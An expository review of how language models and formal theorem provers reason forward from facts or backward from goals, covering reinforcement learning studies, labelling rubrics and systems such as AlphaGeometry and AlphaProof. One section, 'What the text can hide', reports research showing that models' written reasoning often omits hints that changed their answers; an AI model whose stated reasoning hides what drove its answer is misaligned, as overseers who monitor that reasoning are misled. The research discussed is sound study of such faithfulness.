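This result does not necessarily contradict Gandhi and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Early in training, a habit might help a model find answers that earn rewards, then matter less once the model has learned to solve the problems more directly. The domains differ too, since Countdown requires hardly any mathematical knowledge.

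Other researchers don't track backward chaining. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) tracks backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and enumeration. A report that reasoning habits increased during reinforcement learning may therefore contain no information about backward chaining.

### A direct test of direction

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran an experiment on the direction of written reasoning. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers start again from 0 after 10. The prompts replace the digits with arbitrary symbols so a model can't rely on familiar sums, but this section uses ordinary digits because they are easier to follow.

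In an evaluation problem, the model receives a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result. For example, it might start from 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. In arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 10, forward reasoning gives 10, then 9, then 3. In an inversion problem, the model receives the operations and the result and has to find the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, again modulo 11, backward reasoning undoes the last operation to get 2 and then the first to get 10.

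Forward or backward reasoning can solve either type of problem, but the less natural direction requires setting up an equation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. They trained one copy on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the percentage of these longer problems that each copy solved in one attempt.

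| Solutions shown | Inversion, before | Inversion, after | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Backward only | 38.9 | 96.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Mixture | 27.1 | 94.1 | 64.3 | 97.1 |

The model that had seen both directions at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The forward-only model never learned the backward method, although half of its training problems called for it.

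Reinforcement learning also made the backward method itself more reliable, but only when the training problems were harder, as the backward-only model's results on inversion show. After reinforcement learning on problems with two to five operations, the same model solved 25.6% of the longer inversion problems, fewer than before.

When Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the mix of problems, the shares of forward and backward solutions changed to match. When 90% of the problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the solutions ran forward. A decline in backward chaining may therefore reflect the training problems rather than a lost ability. The same process could explain why backward chaining declined in Countdown, if trial and error earned the reward more easily.

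The experiment tests a simple kind of backward reasoning, in which the model undoes a fixed list of operations. Unlike in Countdown, the model never has to choose among several operations that could have come last. This task is closer to solving a flipped problem than to searching through subgoals.

### Creating a habit or amplifying it

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions that it could already produce. Their main evidence is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

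pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Qu (2026) reports in *Primitives and Paths* that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models often catch up with their counterparts trained by reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts. For example, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each.

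*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the version trained by reinforcement learning. If two tokens can elicit the reasoning, the base model must already have had most of that ability before reinforcement learning.

The opposing evidence comes from tasks where researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would have exceeded this limit.

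At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a". Its pretraining contained the separate rules but no merged steps.

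Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplified logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved such circuits even in 1,024 attempts.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. But the merged steps all lead from the given string or circuit towards the answer, so the model learned to reason forward in larger steps rather than to start from the goal.

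Qu argues that the two accounts describe different starting points, which differ in whether the base model has the separate skills a solution needs and whether it ever combines them into a complete solution. To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 52814 into 28145 and then 58145.

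Qwen3-1.7B learned to do each operation perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model never succeeded and so received no reward. After another 100 examples of combined operations, it solved 6.4% of the problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%.

Gemma-3-1B went from 0% to 47.6% without any such examples. Before reinforcement learning, it had also failed every test problem in 64 attempts each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. A few lucky successes were apparently enough to start the learning. A habit that looks absent in a test may therefore just be rare, and reinforcement learning can make it more frequent.

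For backward chaining, the evidence so far favours amplification. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only model comes closest to a direct test, and it didn't learn the backward method even when that method would have earned far more reward. The researchers acknowledge that longer training on harder problems might produce new methods. In Pardinas and colleagues' model, the share of backward chaining rose from about 0% to 1%. This is inconclusive because a share that rounds to zero could mean the model already chained backward on rare occasions, or that it never did. That model had also learned from written reasoning before its reinforcement learning began.

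About 2,000 short worked examples were enough to teach a small model a backward method, which reinforcement learning then made almost fully reliable on suitable problems. An evaluator who finds hardly any backward chaining in a base model therefore can't assume it will stay rare after further training, especially if the new training problems reward it.

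## Counting forward and backward steps in written reasoning

Researchers had language models label the steps in a model's written reasoning to find out how reinforcement learning changes its habits. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, used the same approach on a much larger scale and compared models with people. They defined 28 elements of reasoning, including forward chaining, backward chaining, verification and self-awareness. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these elements in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud.

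Li and colleagues also surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that few studied backward chaining. It was a deliberate part of the research design in 9% of the papers, compared with 54% for verification and 46% for step-by-step organisation. The papers aren't a representative sample, because they were found through a separate search for each element of reasoning. One of those searches was for backward chaining, so 9% may well be higher than its share of the whole field.

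### How a rubric separates the two directions

Pardinas and colleagues found that backward chaining made up one step in a hundred after reinforcement learning, and they published their full labelling instructions. GPT-5.4 first cuts a trace into steps, with every character in exactly one step, and then gives each step one of eight labels. Forward reasoning is the default label and includes applying a rule, computing a value or rewriting an expression. A step counts as backward chaining if it starts from the desired result and derives what a variable must satisfy, often in words such as "to reach X, we need". Finally, GPT-5.4 relabels any step that only repeats an earlier result as non-productive.

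The invented trace below illustrates the rubric. The problem is to find the smallest positive integer *n* for which *n*² + 5*n* + 6 is a multiple of 7.

| Line | Text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the smallest positive *n* that makes *n*² + 5*n* + 6 a multiple of 7. | Problem setup | States the task |
| 2 | *n*² + 5*n* + 6 = (*n* + 2)(*n* + 3). | Forward reasoning | Rewrites an expression |
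| 3 | For this to be a multiple of 7, *n* + 2 or *n* + 3 must be one. | Backward chaining | Concludes what the goal requires |
| 4 | So *n* must be 2 or 3 less than a multiple of 7. | Forward or backward | See below |
| 5 | Try *n* = 4: 16 + 20 + 6 = 42, which is 6 × 7. | Verification | Tests a candidate |
| 6 | The answer is 4. | Final answer | States the result |

Line 4 follows from line 3, so it looks like forward reasoning. But it also moves the requirement one step further back, from *n* + 2 and *n* + 3 to *n* itself. The rubric supports both readings. This ambiguity is common in mathematics, where many steps hold in both directions.

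The choice matters because the trace has few backward steps. Backward chaining makes up one of the six steps if line 4 is counted as forward and two if it is counted as backward. If GPT-5.4 had treated lines 3 and 4 as a single backward step, the share would be one in five.

Li and colleagues don't count steps. For each element, GPT-4.1 marks the passages that show it and gives the whole trace a score of 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Longer traces tend to show more elements, so the researchers adjust each score for the number of words, *w*:

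adjusted score = score × log 368 / log *w*.

Adjusting for length leaves the score of a median trace (368 words) unchanged, but lowers a score of 2 in a 1,000-word trace to 1.71. A trace of a hundred steps could receive a 2 for one clear backward step, even though that step is only 1% of the total. The two studies' figures for backward chaining are therefore not comparable.

### How well labellers agree

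If two labellers often disagree about the same text, a count says as much about the labeller as about the trace. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Correcting for chance is essential when a label is rare. Suppose two labellers each pick 1% of steps at random and call them backward chaining. They agree on about 98% of steps, but kappa is 0. Uncorrected figures are therefore hard to interpret. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, reports that pairs of labelling methods agreed on more than 85% of steps when sorting them into reflection, backtracking and everything else.

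Reported kappa values vary widely. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026), human and language model labels for eight types of step in coding traces agreed well (kappa 0.816). But in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.29 on traces from reasoning models, and 0.48 after they relabelled the traces. For models without reasoning training, relabelling raised kappa only from 0.15 to 0.19.

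Counts of a behaviour are less reliable than judgements about whether it occurs at all. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) found a kappa of 0.712 between people and a language model on whether a trace contained backtracking, but low agreement on how many times it occurred.

These values are a poor measure of agreement on backward chaining in particular, since a rare label barely affects overall agreement. Pardinas and colleagues don't report how well their labels match human ones. Li and colleagues refined their instructions on a pilot set that two people had scored, but they report agreement only for their survey of papers, where it was moderate.

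### Labels for connections, and labels drawn from the traces

Labels for the connections between steps might seem better suited to showing direction than labels for the steps themselves. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 labels for steps, such as reasoning, planning and reflection, and 14 for connections, such as "infer", "verify" and "backtrack". Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces, with two people working independently on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for steps and 0.919 for connections. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Giving both annotators the same division into steps helped them agree.

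The best language models matched the human labels well for steps (F1 score 0.865) but less well for connections (0.646). So connections, which are the most relevant to the direction of reasoning, are harder to label automatically.

ReasoningFlow has no label for backward chaining, and every connection runs from an earlier step to a later one. In the invented trace, the connection from line 3 to line 4 would probably be labelled "infer", as any forward deduction would. The annotators most often disagreed about whether a step was reasoning or something else. For example, one step stated that the midpoint formula could be used to find a point's coordinates, which one annotator labelled reasoning and the other planning. Such a sentence mentions both a known fact and a goal, so whether it is a forward or backward step would be just as debatable.

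Another approach derives the categories from the traces. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), people described the steps in some traces, grouped the descriptions into categories and tested the categories on 425 further traces. Agreement between two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.705.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, automated the process. A language model compares two models' traces for the same question and proposes features that distinguish them. A simple classifier then uses these features to predict which model wrote a new trace. If the classifier fails, the language model proposes more features. The method identified the source of 80–100% of traces when the two models differed substantially in size, family or specialisation. For models of different sizes, it was on average 11.7% more accurate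 than a fixed set of categories taken from Gandhi and colleagues' study of the four habits in Countdown.

The method also found habits that researchers might not have thought to list. For example, a model specialised in code wrote Python functions to solve 20% of a set of mathematics problems. Taxonomies from five separate runs became similar after enough iterations. But the method looks only for differences, so it isn't designed to pick up backward chaining if two models use it equally often.

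### People and models on the same problems

For their direct comparison, Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that require no special expertise. Ten are story problems with a definite answer, ten ask for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten are case analyses with several interests to weigh. One diagnosis problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. The 1,346 human traces came from 236 people, and each of 15 models produced one trace per problem. The table gives the average adjusted scores.

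| | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Backward chaining | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

People and models both showed much more forward than backward chaining. Averaged over all traces, people scored 1.11 for forward and 0.35 for backward chaining, and models scored 1.69 and 0.46. The models' higher scores don't indicate a special preference for either direction, because models scored higher than people on 25 of the 28 elements. People who think aloud also tend to leave out well-practised steps.

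Forward chaining was among the elements most closely linked to correct answers in both people and models. Backward chaining was weakly linked to correct answers in people. In models, its score was twice as high in correct traces as in incorrect ones, a larger ratio than for forward chaining but a smaller absolute difference.

Problem type may explain part of these links. From story problems to case analyses, forward chaining fell by 0.72 in people and 0.64 in models, while backward chaining rose by 0.24 and 0.14. If story problems were also easier to get right, forward chaining would appear in more correct traces even if it did not help produce correct answers. For the same reason, the table could understate the value of backward chaining.

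There is some evidence that the value of forward chaining depends on the problem. Li and colleagues extracted the sequence of elements most closely linked to success for each type of problem. The sequences for people and models both began with forward chaining on story problems, but neither included it on case analyses. "Correct" also has a weaker meaning for case analyses. They have no single right answer, so GPT-4.1 judged whether a response was at least as good as a reference answer.

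### Experts who work forward

Research on human problem solving gives another reason not to treat backward chaining as a sign of skill. *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) reported that novices tended to work backward from the quantity they had to find, while experts worked forward from the quantities they were given.

Suppose a car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for 5 seconds, and the question is how far it travels. A novice might start with the distance, which is average speed times time. That requires the average speed, which is half the final speed, and the final speed is acceleration times time. An expert would first calculate the final speed of 10 metres per second, then the average speed of 5 metres per second, and then the distance of 25 metres. Both use the same three equations, but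 the novice finds them in the opposite order.

Experts recognise the kind of problem and know which calculations will lead to the answer, so forward chaining wastes little effort. Novices lack that knowledge and need the goal to decide which equation to use. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) found a related difference in how people sort physics problems. Experts grouped them by underlying principle, such as conservation of energy, and novices by surface features, such as an inclined plane.

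Later work extended and questioned this picture. Patel and Groen (1986) found that specialists who correctly diagnosed a medical case reasoned forward from the patient's findings when explaining it, although MYCIN, the medical expert system, had mainly worked backward. Sweller (1988) argued that means-ends analysis takes up so much of a novice's attention that it can interfere with learning. But Priest and Lindsay (1992) found that novices in mechanics also reasoned forward, and they put more weight on experts' ability to plan a solution. The direction of reasoning is therefore an uncertain guide to expertise, even in people.

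Li and colleagues' study suggests that calculating forward at once isn't always a sign of mastery, though it can't settle the matter because they didn't sort their participants by expertise. Models' traces began with forward chaining more often than with any other element, in 36% of algorithmic problems and 45% of diagnosis problems. But the sequences most closely linked to success on these problems began with picking out the relevant information.

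A model that does more backward chaining may have learned to use the goal better, or it may be facing problems for which it has no ready procedure. A model that does less may have lost the habit, or it may now recognise the problem and go straight to a solution. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by comparing models on problems of the same type and difficulty, including some unlike those in training. If backward chaining became rarer on familiar problems while accuracy did not fall on unfamiliar ones, the cause would more likely be practice than a loss of ability.

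### What the text can hide

Even perfect labels would describe only the text. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with hints about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had affected the answer.

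A model could leave out its search in the same way. In the invented trace, it might have tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 in its activations, found that 4 works and then written line 3 as an explanation. Line 3 would then count as backward chaining, although the search ran forward. Wording can also hide a backward step. If line 3 read "7 is prime, so it divides the product only if it divides one of the factors", it would probably count as forward reasoning under the rubric, even if the model had chosen that fact by working from the goal.

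Lee and colleagues compared the connections between steps that a reader sees in the text with a causal measure. The measure blocks a model's attention to one step and records how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. On competition mathematics problems, these effects predicted the textual connections better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each step depends on the nearest ones. The text may therefore be a poor indicator of which steps the model used. The measure may also be inaccurate, because the distance between steps can by itself add noise.

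Much of a trace also doesn't contribute to the final answer. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of incorrect steps had no connection to the answer, 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. A count gives a backward step on an abandoned branch the same weight as one the solution depends on.

The text is still informative about the quality of a model's work, even if it is an incomplete record of how the model did it. Lee and colleagues found that 78.1% of the steps a model later commented on favourably were correct, compared with 45.6% of those it commented on unfavourably. When a model corrected a recent step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%, and the corrected versions were more likely to contribute to a correct final answer.

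Finding the same categories in a model's activations would be only limited evidence that the steps differ in direction. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) examines how well activations distinguish eight types of labelled step. But activations also represent wording, so a probe might separate "we need" from "therefore" without detecting the direction of inference.

### Testing whether a step matters

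Researchers have to change a reasoning habit to find out whether it is useful. Chen and colleagues had small Qwen3 models summarise their reasoning on science questions, then add steps typical of correct traces and remove steps typical of incorrect ones. The models expanded the edited summaries into full traces and answered again. Accuracy rose by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four models. In the fourth, summarising reduced accuracy so much that the edited traces did worse than the originals, though better than unedited summaries expanded the same way. The experiment changed habits such as repeatedly evaluating the same information, so it doesn't measure the value of backward chaining.

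Li and colleagues turned their successful sequences into instructions and gave them to 15 models. The five most accurate models gained 5.3 percentage points on average, while the five least accurate lost 3.6. The top five gained the most on dilemmas, an average of 18.8 points. The instructions for dilemmas named neither forward nor backward chaining, so a model can evidently reason much better without being told which direction to work in.

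To test a single backward step, a researcher could follow Li and colleagues' suggestion of changing one element and watching the answer. The researcher edits line 3 to say only that *n* + 2 must be a multiple of 7, then lets the model continue. If it answers 5 instead of 4, the written subgoal has influenced the answer. If it still answers 4, it may have filled in the missing case or may never have relied on line 3. Repeating the test on many problems, with edits to forward steps for comparison, would show whether backward steps have more influence than forward steps. It would not show how the model arrived at the subgoal, which again requires interventions on its activations.

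## Theorem provers that deduce forward and reduce goals backward

It is easier to tell whether a step works from the facts or from the goal in formal mathematics than in written reasoning, where labellers can disagree. Formal proofs are written in languages precise enough for a program to check every step, and some of these languages have different commands for deriving a new fact and for replacing a goal with simpler ones. People also wrote much of the software that searches for formal proofs, so its direction is often visible in the design. Neural networks choose what to try at each step.

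### Geometry by forward deduction

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine starts from the premises and derives every statement its rules allow, until it reaches the goal or can derive nothing new. Its geometric rules have the same if-then form as the six rules in the first example. The engine alternates between applying these rules and running an algebra routine for angles, ratios and distances. The routine can deduce, for instance, that *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*.

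This is forward chaining, which is practical here because a figure with a fixed number of points yields a manageable number of facts. The engine usually finishes in seconds or a few minutes. But many proofs need a point that isn't in the original figure, and there are infinitely many ways to add one. When the engine can't deduce any new statements, the language model proposes a point, and the engine starts again with the larger figure.

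In Trinh and colleagues' simplest example, triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof by itself, so the language model adds a point D.

| Step | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | premise | AB = AC |
| 2 | language model | let D be the midpoint of BC |
| 3 | engine, from 2 | BD = DC, and D lies on the line BC |
| 4 | engine, from 1 and 3 | triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so ∠ABD = ∠ACD |
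| 5 | engine, from 3 and 4 | ∠ABC = ∠ACB |

A person might find D by reasoning backward. The angles would be equal if they belonged to two matching triangles, so it would help to divide the figure in two. The engine never reasons backward. The language model might, since it receives both the premises and the goal, but the proof doesn't show how it chose D.

The model learned from proofs that the engine had found by forward deduction. Suppose a random figure contains the same triangle and the midpoints D of BC and E of AC. The engine derives everything it can, including the equal angles. A traceback procedure then follows the deductions from the equal angles back to the premises they depend on, which include D but not E. The result can be stated without D, so the program moves D from the premises into the proof, as a construction. The training text gives the triangle, then the goal, then a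 proof that begins by constructing D.

Traceback runs from a conclusion to its premises, but it isn't backward chaining, because the engine has already found the proof. The language model has the harder task of predicting D from the triangle and the goal before anyone has found a proof. Forward search can thus produce examples that teach a network to consider the goal when choosing a construction.

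Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises and obtained 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed an added point. They trained a 151-million-parameter model on all the proofs, then on those 9 million, and tested it on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for high-school students.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
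|---|---|
| Engine without algebra | 7 |
| Full engine | 14 |
| Full engine, with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with points chosen by human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The last four systems share the same deduction engine, so their differences come from how they add points. The trained model chose points much better than the human-written rules. The model also needed to learn what the engine could do with a point. Without the first training stage, which consisted mostly of proofs with no added points, AlphaGeometry solved only 21 problems.

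### How much the goal matters in geometry

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of their 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000–2024. The original AlphaGeometry solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. AlphaGeometry2's deduction engine is over 300 times faster than the original's, but it solves only 16 of the problems by itself.

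AlphaGeometry2 also gives its language model more information about the goal. Before the model proposes a point, the engine runs twice, once from the premises alone and once assuming the goal is also true. The model receives the facts from the first run, followed by the extra facts from the second. It also receives facts that appear true when the program measures the diagram.

The engine derives the extra facts by reasoning forward from the goal. These facts follow from the goal but may not be enough to prove it, so they aren't subgoals. They can still be useful hints, because many geometric deductions also hold in reverse.

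A similar system does about as well when its language model is not given the goal. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes Seed-Geometry, whose model receives only the figure and proposes points that might help prove some theorem or other. The system uses the goal only to check whether it has solved the problem. Seed-Geometry solved 43 of the same 50 problems. Its developers had found that leaving out the goal made training and solving more manageable.

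The comparison shows that solving olympiad geometry isn't evidence of backward reasoning, because a system with a fast enough engine can add plausible points and check whether the engine deduces the goal. It doesn't show that knowing the goal is useless, since the two systems differ in their rules, engines and searches.

### Tactics that work on the goal

Most other formal provers use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that Lean users often build proofs with tactics, which are commands that change the list of known facts and open goals. Users apply tactics until no goals remain, and then a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof.

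The six-rule example from the beginning can be written in Lean. Suppose the facts D and E have the names `hD` and `hE`, rules 1, 2 and 4 have the names `rule1`, `rule2` and `rule4`, and the goal is A. Three lines are enough:

| Tactic | Effect | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `have hB : B := rule2 hD hE` | forward: derives B from D and E and adds it to the known facts | A |
| `apply rule1 hB` | backward: A needs B and C, and B is known, so only C remains | C |
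| `exact rule4 hE` | proves C from E | none |

The commands show the direction of the first two steps. But Lean also accepts the one-line proof `exact rule1 (rule2 hD hE) (rule4 hE)`, which uses the same rules and doesn't show where the reasoning began. Like any finished proof, a tactic proof also omits the failed attempts that might show how a system found it.

### AlphaProof's search through subgoals

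*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, which searches through tactics. Its 3-billion-parameter network takes the current facts and goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search tries the proposed tactics in Lean, discards those that fail and builds a tree from the results.

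The tree has two kinds of branching. Several tactics may apply to a goal, and only one has to lead to a proof. A tactic may also split a goal into several subgoals, all of which the system must prove. For example, it may split "P and Q" into P and Q.

To choose a tactic, the search calculates a score for each one. In slightly simplified form, this is

score = *Q* + *c* × *π* × √*N* / (*n* + 1).

*Q* is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and *π* is the probability the network assigns to the tactic. *N* counts visits to all the tactics available at that point, *n* counts visits to this one, and *c* controls how much the search explores. The search therefore tries a promising tactic first, but favors it less if repeated visits don't lead to a proof.

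When choosing among subgoals, the search replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q*, so it favours the subgoal that looks hardest. *Q* equals γ^(*t* − 1), where *t* is the estimated number of tactics still needed and γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, subgoals estimated to need 2 and 6 tactics would have *Q* values of 0.90 and 0.59. The second would score higher, 0.41 against 0.10, before the exploration term is added. This matches artint.info's advice to start with the subgoal most likely to fail.

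Each tactic lowers the reward by one point, but when a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. A split into subgoals that need 2 and 6 tactics lowers the reward by 6 points, while a split into two that need 4 each lowers it by 4. Training therefore encourages the network to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof first learned from text and code, then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in human-written Lean proofs. For reinforcement learning, a language model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. Some statements were mistranslations, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. The network learned only from successful attempts.

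AlphaProof's designers built in the search through goals and subgoals, but its network can propose both forward and backward tactics, and the reward doesn't favour either. In one of the paper's examples, a tactic introduces *p*, the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, which adds a new object to the problem much as AlphaGeometry adds a point. So the network partly learns which direction to work in, although the success rates don't measure how often it uses each.

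Reinforcement learning made the search far more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 rounds of search each, while earlier versions couldn't match that even with vastly more rounds. With 12 hours on one Google AI chip per problem, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems. For the hardest problems, it also generated hundreds of thousands of variants and trained on them, which raised the figure to 58.3%, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

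At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (July 2024). People translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it proved.

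### Lemmas before the theorem

A single tactic is a small step in a long proof, so many later provers work with lemmas, intermediate results that help prove the main theorem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) presents lemmas as a compromise between checking every tactic and checking only a complete proof.

The original Seed-Prover writes its lemmas before the theorem, and a penalty during training encourages this order. In a toy example, it proves 1 + 2 = 3 by first proving 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. There is little reason to choose the second lemma unless one is already working toward the theorem. Putting lemmas first is therefore not evidence that a system found them by forward reasoning.

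For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover also proposes thousands of conjectures, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one and keeps those it proves. After days of work, it may have several thousand facts. This is closer to forward chaining and has the same drawback, that many of the facts are irrelevant. A language model rates each fact's relevance to the problem, and the system also favours facts that were hard to prove, since these were often crucial to the final proof.

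The company Harmonic's system, described in *Aristotle* (2025), chooses its lemmas differently:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It breaks that proof into a sequence of short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean.
3. A tactic search like AlphaProof's tries to prove the lemmas, then the theorem.
4. If the theorem remains unproved, the model revises the list, keeping the lemmas that the search has proved.

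The lemmas lead up to the theorem, but the system selects them from an attempted proof of that theorem. When the system searches for a proof of each lemma, it again breaks the goal into subgoals. Aristotle therefore combines forward and backward reasoning at different scales. The informal proof in the first step could have come from reasoning in either direction.

Both companies' systems proved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, though ByteDance's finished one proof after the deadline. On the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of 12 problems, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

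*Goedel-Architect* (2026) starts from a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas that all lead to the target theorem. The system tries to prove each lemma, then revises the whole graph based on what failed.

### Leaving the direction to the model

A comparison in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether designers still need to prescribe such a structure. It gave language models a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, sees the errors and submits a proof when it is ready. If the checker rejects the proof, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. The loop includes no instruction to plan, write lemmas or divide the problem.

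The simple loop, using the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, proved 598 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam competitions. Goedel-Architect proved 597 with four attempts per problem and guidance from informal proofs. The estimated cost per problem was $1.08 for the loop and $1.47 for Goedel-Architect. A year earlier, Seed-Prover had solved 331 of 657.

PutnamBench now leaves little room to measure further progress. With GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of the 672 problems in one attempt each and the last two with further attempts. *Eureka* (2026) reports that a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also proved 670 without task-specific training. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Moalla and colleagues' loop proved all six problems from the 2026 IMO.

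Dividing a problem may still be useful despite this result. A model in the loop can write lemmas or work back from the goal, but it has to decide whether to do so itself. The designers' other choices also matter. Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems in the loop when it had tools for searching Lean's library, inspecting definitions and testing fragments, but only 49 without them.

Prescribed workflows kept a small advantage in a few cases. On 23 graduate-level theorems, the workflow MerLean proved ten with Claude Opus 4.7, while the simple loop proved nine. The loop proved more than ten with a newer model, but Moalla and colleagues didn't run MerLean with that model.

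The table separates what the designers fixed from what they left to the network.

| System | Fixed by the designers | Left to the network |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | geometry rules, forward deduction | which point to add |
| AlphaProof | Lean's rules, search through goals and subgoals | which tactic to propose, how hard a goal looks |
| Seed-Prover | Lean's rules, lemmas before the theorem | which lemmas to write and how to prove them |
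| Aristotle | Lean's rules, informal proof before lemmas | the informal proof, lemmas and tactics |
| Simple loop | Lean's rules, tools, when to stop | whether and how to divide the problem |

AlphaGeometry's engine is built to deduce forward, so forward deduction in its proofs reveals nothing about what the network learned. The simple loop is more informative about the model because the software leaves the direction open. But the model chooses the direction in its reasoning, where the evidence is as uncertain as it is for any other chain of thought.

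### Proofs of open problems

Formal provers have also settled open problems. AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, resolved nine posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the system maintains a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with some subgoals still unproved. Language models modify the sketches and can pass individual subgoals to AlphaProof, while other models rank the sketches by how promising they look.

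This design divides goals into subgoals, but the nine results don't depend on it. According to *Eureka*, a basic loop of writing and checking matched all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. In a separate comparison, the full system proved one Erdős problem that Moalla and colleagues' loop did not prove in sixteen attempts.

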